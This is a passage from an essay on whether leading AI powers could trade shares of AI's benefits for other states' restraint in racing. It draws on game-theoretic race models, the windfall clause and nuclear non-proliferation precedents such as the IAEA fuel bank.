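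O'Keefe warns that a recipient might leave the group and keep what it had received, so the benefits have to be useful without helping a country that breaks its promise. This favours cash and hosted access, which the givers can stop, over model weights, which they can't recover. Possible benefits include subsidised use of models, help adapting them to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, and training. O'Keefe wants recipient countries to help design the package from the start, because some in the Global South feel that the IAEA's similar programmes fell short of their promises.

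In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Justen describes benefit-sharing as a tool of American strategy. The United States could use it to recruit countries to a safety coalition, or to secure a lead large enough that its developers could slow down for safety work. It might give a competitor access to AI systems that are useful mainly for defence, in exchange for a credible promise to stop certain high-risk development and not to steal model weights. It could limit what it gave away by sharing models one to three generations old, slowing them down, filtering their answers or supplying systems that do only one job.

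Justen doubts that such benefits would be enough to persuade China to stop developing extremely advanced AI, because China would be relying on a promise from a country that had gained complete control of a powerful technology. The United States might therefore have to share power as well, for example by giving China a say in how it develops and uses its strongest models. Justen accepts that the distinction between sharing benefits and sharing power is blurred, since a large enough payment that the giver can't take back also gives the recipient power.

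Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, quoted in *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China*, proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain "robust military superiority (the stick)" and offer AI's benefits to more and more countries as "the carrot". Countries that accepted would support the coalition's strategy to promote democracy. Its adversaries would become increasingly isolated, and would eventually do better by giving up the competition and taking the same deal.

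By June 2026, Amodei had turned this into a list of policies in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wants coalition members to share chips and chip-making equipment freely with each other and deny them to adversaries. Members would also defend one another, coordinate their rules on dangerous AI, reject AI-powered repression and help bring the benefits to developing countries. For example, they could align their approval rules for medicines so that AI-developed drugs reached patients sooner. Each country would keep authority over its own affairs, and the coalition would admit less democratic countries if they met its standards.

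Under O'Keefe's proposal, all members would accept limits on their own developers. Amodei also wants binding rules at home, but his coalition would try to stay ahead of its rivals. The physicist Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calls this strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests, because winning such a race means building systems that nobody yet knows how to control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would limit the scale of AI training, track chips to verify the limits and leave people free to use current AI systems. The main benefit to each of the two leading countries would be the other's restraint.

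### What the United States and China offer now

The American government came close to a formal bargain in January 2025 with its "AI diffusion rule", which regulated exports of advanced chips and the storage of advanced model weights around the world. The rule divided countries into three groups (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Close allies faced almost no restrictions, and countries under American arms embargoes, such as China, faced the strictest. Most other countries could buy a limited number of chips, and a government could double its limit by bringing its export controls and security rules into line with American ones. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect, so a government that had been preparing to comply would have received nothing in return.

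Washington has since relied on separate deals and looser partnerships. In July 2025 President Trump ordered officials to promote exports of complete American AI packages, from chips to applications. Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led framework within 48 hours of each other in January 2026, according to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026). In November the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*, which cites the *Financial Times*.

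The restraint in these deals mostly concerns China. In 2024, for example, the Emirati AI company G42 secured a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft after agreeing to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, suggests discouraging rivals more subtly. It advises the American government to support useful AI applications abroad so that other countries feel less need for the computing power to build leading models themselves. Countries would not have to promise restraint, because one with good enough services might not build its own.

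China has also made offers. In 2024 it announced a plan to help developing countries build AI skills, including ten training workshops by the end of 2025, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, probably based in Shanghai. Chinese companies also publish strong open-weight models, although the government's draft export rules could limit future releases. China has not publicly asked recipients to stop building their own models. O'Keefe expects that a coalition with strict safety rules would have to compete with such "laissez-faire" offers, because a country that can get similar systems without conditions has less reason to accept conditions.

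### When a state would take the offer

A simple calculation illustrates what the promised share has to outweigh. The numbers are invented, and the calculation does not come from any of the writers discussed here.

Suppose a state is deciding whether to race for a decisive lead in AI. Let V be the value of winning, p the state's chance of winning and c the cost of racing. The leader offers a share s of V if the state stays out, and q is the chance that the leader keeps this promise. A state that races forfeits the share. It can expect pV − c from racing and q × s × V from staying out. Dividing both by V, it races if

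p − c/V > q × s

| Situation | p | c/V | s | q | Racing (p − c/V) | Staying out (q × s) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The promise is certain | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.08 | Stays out |
| The promise is as likely to fail as to hold | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.04 | Races |
| Transferred knowledge doubles its chance of winning | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.08 | Races |
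| Donated chips make racing cheaper | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.08 | Races |
| Export controls make racing dearer, and the promise is doubtful | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.04 | Stays out |

With the numbers in the first row, the state stays out if it believes the promise is more than 75 per cent likely to be kept. If the leader transfers knowledge that doubles the state's chance of winning, even a completely reliable promise of 8 per cent is too small, and the leader would have to offer more than 16 per cent. The export controls in the last row make a doubtful promise sufficient, which is why Amodei and O'Keefe combine benefits with limits on chips.

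By the same calculation, such a bargain would do little for the poorest countries. A country with no chance of winning the race would stay out even if nobody paid it, so the leader has no strategic reason to offer it anything. Money would go to the countries most able to race instead of those most in need. A poor country would have to bargain with something else, such as minerals, a site for data centres or its vote at the United Nations, or rely on moral arguments.

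A state that fears a rival's victory needs a much larger offer to stay out of the race. Suppose it expects that victory to hurt it as much as its own would help it. Staying out then makes the harm certain, while racing gives the state a 10 per cent chance of avoiding it. This raises the value of racing by 0.10, to 0.16, and the state races even if the promise is certain to be kept. The leader could offer security guarantees, which would probably matter more to a frightened state than a larger payment.

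### How sharing can draw a state into a race

The table treats a transfer of knowledge as simply increasing the recipient's chance of winning. The working paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models what happens when a trailing state catches up. Two states learn about a dangerous technology over time. At each stage, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version gives it a better chance of winning but raises the risk of a disaster for both states. The paper assumes that both states prefer losing to a disaster, and uses "enmity" to mean how bad it is for a state to lose.

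Sharing technical knowledge could help a trailing state catch up, which raises the risk of disaster in some cases and lowers it in others. If enmity is moderate, or the trailing state is too weak to have much chance in the race, it waits to deploy the technology until it catches up, so catching up raises the risk. If enmity is high and the trailing state is fairly capable, it already takes the risk of deploying technology it barely understands. Catching up then lowers the risk, because the state can get the same performance more safely.

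Stafford and colleagues model the effects of a smaller gap, but not the decision to share. Their results suggest that the same transfer could be dangerous in one country and helpful in another, so a government would need to know how desperate the recipient was. Reducing enmity is more dependable, because it never raises the risk of disaster in their model. Money or useful services could help if they made a rival's victory less frightening.

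Even sharing knowledge about safety can backfire. In one example with low enmity between two states, both always deploy their most powerful versions when each attempt carries less than about a 17 per cent risk of disaster. Above about 20 per cent, neither deploys anything while one of them is ahead. A safety improvement that cut the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would lead both to deploy and make a disaster more likely overall, although a larger improvement would make the race safer.

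### Why payments may not last

A leader could share knowledge without letting the other state catch up. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a working paper, models a deal in which the leader passes on one older discovery each time it makes a new one. The gap between the two states stays the same, and the trailing state does no research. If the leader stops sharing or the trailing state starts researching, both resume racing. Both states also suffer fewer accidents under the deal, because only one is trying out new technology.

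The deal works only if the leader's advantage is neither too small nor too large. In one example, both states cooperate when the leader is two discoveries ahead. At a gap of one, the trailing state thinks it can win and races. At three or more, the leader no longer fears the trailing state and stops sharing. If losing the race is much less harmful, the leader prefers not to share at any gap. The deal can hold without perfect monitoring. In some versions of the model, the trailing state refrains from research even though it could do it secretly, because the research is expensive and an accident would expose it.

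Payments do not add to the trailing state's knowledge, and the leader keeps advancing. Suppose the state in the earlier calculation starts with a 10 per cent chance of winning, which falls to 5 per cent after some years without research. Racing is then worth only 0.01, so the leader can cut the promised share from 8 per cent to 2 per cent without provoking a race. If the chance falls below 4 per cent, the leader can stop paying. A state that foresees this will not accept the deal.

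Stafford and Trager find this problem when discoveries come quickly but the decisive breakthrough is a long way off. They also find cases in which payments work and sharing knowledge does not, so neither arrangement is always better. They mention access through a programming interface as another way to compensate the trailing state but do not model it. Such access also lets the gap keep growing, so it probably has the same weakness as payments.

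If the makers of advanced AI keep the technical knowledge to themselves, they avoid strengthening a rival, but they also remove the rival's main means of making them keep their promise to share the benefits. Justen suggests small, reversible steps. For example, China might halt its most advanced AI work without dismantling the programme, so that it could restart if the United States broke the agreement. Other options include inspections, a record of kept promises, and valuable assets that a neutral party holds and hands over if one side defaults. Justen thinks all of these could fail if AI made one state so powerful that it could break its promises with almost no consequences.

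### A windfall clause between rival developers

In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) ask whether companies already racing to develop AI would be more careful if they promised to share the benefits. In their model, each company chooses how much safety work to do, and more of it slows the company down. The fastest company wins, and its level of safety determines the chance of avoiding a disaster that destroys the prize for everyone. The companies differ in ability, and each would prefer a rival's victory to a disaster.

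When the developers know each other's abilities, the winner's level of safety equals its lead divided by the enmity between the developers, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and each developer values a rival's victory half as much as its own, which makes enmity 0.5. Safety is then 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60 per cent.

A windfall clause makes winning less important because the winner gives part of the prize to good causes that both companies value. If each company values a donated dollar at 60 cents, the formulas of Bova and colleagues imply that a pledge of about 71 per cent of the prize would make the leader completely safe. Both companies would gain, with the leader's expected gain rising from 40 to about 71 per cent of the prize because it would no longer risk losing everything in a disaster.

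In the main example, two companies of unknown ability agree before the race on a clause to donate prize money. Without the clause, the risk of disaster is about 23 per cent. If both companies value a donated dollar at 60 cents or more, both gain by pledging the whole prize. The clause becomes more attractive as the race becomes more dangerous, for example when more companies join. The companies usually have little reason to leave the agreement once they learn who is ahead.

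The clause binds nobody until every competitor has signed, so one refusal would block it. Bova and colleagues also assume that the winner pays, although they recognise that a company with an enormous windfall might disrupt legal proceedings. That assumption is even harder to accept for states. The United States and China would both have to sign, and the loser would have to trust the winner to pay even though the winner no longer feared it. But in the model both sides gain from a safer race, which gives states a reason besides charity to want such a promise.

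### Nuclear power without nuclear weapons

Most proposals of this kind cite nuclear energy as a precedent. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations on 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower offered to share the peaceful uses of nuclear technology. The IAEA followed in 1957. The United States helped dozens of countries with research reactors, fuel and training, so it shared some technical knowledge as well as benefits.

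Countries without nuclear weapons later had help with peaceful nuclear energy written into a treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to stop weapons technology from spreading to any more states. Other governments objected that this would permanently divide the world into countries with the weapons and countries without. Their objections mattered because several of them could have built a bomb within about a decade. The final text of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the United Nations endorsed in 1968, promised its members "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful nuclear energy.

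Stafford and Trager see the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as evidence that the kind of bargain they propose can work. About 40 countries have had the ability to build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. They say civilian nuclear help seems to have mattered for Egypt and Ukraine. They also report the scholar Swango's objection that the United States made no commitment to help members when it ratified the treaty, and assisted some countries that had not joined. Alliances with nuclear powers probably also persuaded many governments not to build nuclear weapons.

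Ukraine's experience shows how such a promise can fail. In 1994 it agreed to send the Soviet warheads on its territory to Russia. In exchange it received fuel for its power stations and assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain about its security and borders. Russia delivered the fuel, but it seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. India's first nuclear explosion, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that ran with heavy water from the United States. Most major suppliers then began to require recipients to accept non-proliferation agreements. Some of the studies that Stafford and Trager cite find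 that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons. One of these also finds that treaty members were less likely to start a weapons programme.

### The fuel bank

A nuclear fuel bank in Kazakhstan comes closer to sharing the benefit of nuclear power while withholding the knowledge of how to enrich uranium. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to just under 5 per cent, but the machines that make this fuel can also enrich uranium for a bomb. A country that can always buy fuel has less reason to build the machines. The IAEA therefore owns a reserve of 90 tonnes, about enough to fill one large reactor. If a country's normal supply is cut off for political reasons, it can buy from the reserve at the market price, provided it meets the agency's inspection requirements.

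The IAEA's nuclear fuel bank cost about $150 million. A charity backed by Warren Buffett pledged the first $50 million on condition that governments gave another $100 million. The fuel arrived in 2019, and no country is known to have used it. The bank is meant to reassure governments, so it can succeed without being used, but it is hard to tell whether any country gave up enrichment because of it. When the IAEA's board approved the plan in 2010, Brazil, Argentina and South Africa were among the countries that abstained. Some developing countries had feared that a guaranteed supply would become a reason to deny them the right to enrich uranium themselves. The bank's rules do not require them to give up that right.

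In a 2009 agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates promised not to enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used fuel. South Korean companies then built four reactors there, which now supply about a quarter of the country's electricity.

Iran refused to rely on foreign fuel. In the 1970s it had invested in Eurodif, an enrichment plant in France, but after the 1979 revolution and a long dispute it never received any fuel from the plant. Iranian officials have cited this to justify enriching uranium at home. Iran may also have had military reasons, but its argument carried weight with other countries because it had paid for fuel it never received.

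An AI equivalent of the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank could guarantee countries a minimum amount of computing time or hosted access if their usual provider cut them off. The IAEA can own fuel without being able to make it, but an international body could provide an AI model only if a developer gave it the weights or promised to keep supplying the service. Power reactor fuel also has few other uses, while a general-purpose model can help with many tasks, including cyberattacks, so the body would need to monitor how people used it.

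### The dependence objection

Iran's complaint is an example of a general objection to benefits that come without technical knowledge. The economist Albert Hirschman made a similar argument about foreign trade in 1945. Applied to AI, it has four steps:

1. The giver can withdraw the benefit.
2. The recipient can't replace it quickly or cheaply.
3. The recipient would therefore lose much more than the giver if the arrangement ended.
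4. The giver can use this difference to demand things that were never part of the deal.

The first step is plainly true of hosted access, and Justen lists the ability to cut it off as a useful feature. The second becomes truer over time if the recipient has also agreed not to build its own systems, because its engineers move abroad or never learn the work. The fourth is less certain, because a giver that made unreasonable demands would frighten its other partners and might push the recipient towards a competitor. The recipient could also threaten to end its restraint, but that would be a serious threat only if it could still race.

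A recipient could protect itself against losing its supply by keeping a stockpile. A power company can store enough reactor fuel for years, which gives its government time to find another supplier. Nobody can store a hosted model's future answers, but a country can keep open weights that it has already downloaded. A neutral party could also hold a copy of the model and release it if the provider breaks the contract. Software companies already make similar arrangements for their code. For a powerful model, however, this would conflict with O'Keefe's condition that a country that breaks its promises must not end up with the weights.

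A state would be better protected against losing access if it had several suppliers. The United States agreed in 1963 to supply fuel for India's Tarapur power station, but it stopped after India refused to open all its nuclear sites to inspectors, a condition set by a 1978 American law. France took over the supply in 1982. India lost some time and money but still did not open all its sites. A country could likewise use both American and Chinese AI systems. Two American providers would protect it less, because the US government could order both to stop. If a coalition coordinated its export controls, as O'Keefe and Amodei propose, its members would act like a single supplier.

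Recipients could also have a vote on when the giver may cut them off. A fixed list of permitted reasons, such as proven misuse, would help, as would a body on which recipients had real power. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that the United States and China back the same leading laboratory, which would make them partners instead of a giver and a recipient. Smaller countries are unlikely to get such an offer. A vote also means little if the servers are in the giver's territory and its government can order the company running them to ignore the result.

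India greatly reduced its dependence on foreign suppliers by building its own nuclear reactors, using a design based on Canada's. A complete ban on building AI would prevent countries from doing the same with AI, but a limit on the largest training runs would leave room for smaller national models. A country could run its tax office and hospitals on its own modest model and use hosted systems for harder work. If the provider cut off access, some services would get worse, but they would not stop.

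Even with these replies, it remains unclear whether making benefits conditional is fair. A threat makes people worse off if they refuse, while an offer normally does not. The coalition's plan contains both, since Amodei also wants to make the disadvantages of staying outside it clear. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh would object to the offer as well as the threat. They trace the idea of a universal claim to AI's benefits partly to the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gives everyone the right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits. If people already have a right to some of AI's gains, a government that withholds them until another state cooperates is bargaining with something it owes. A bargain would be easier to defend if it guaranteed basic services, such as medical advice, to everyone and attached conditions only to extra benefits. People would then not lose their clinic's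 AI system because their government refused to join, a decision they had no part in.
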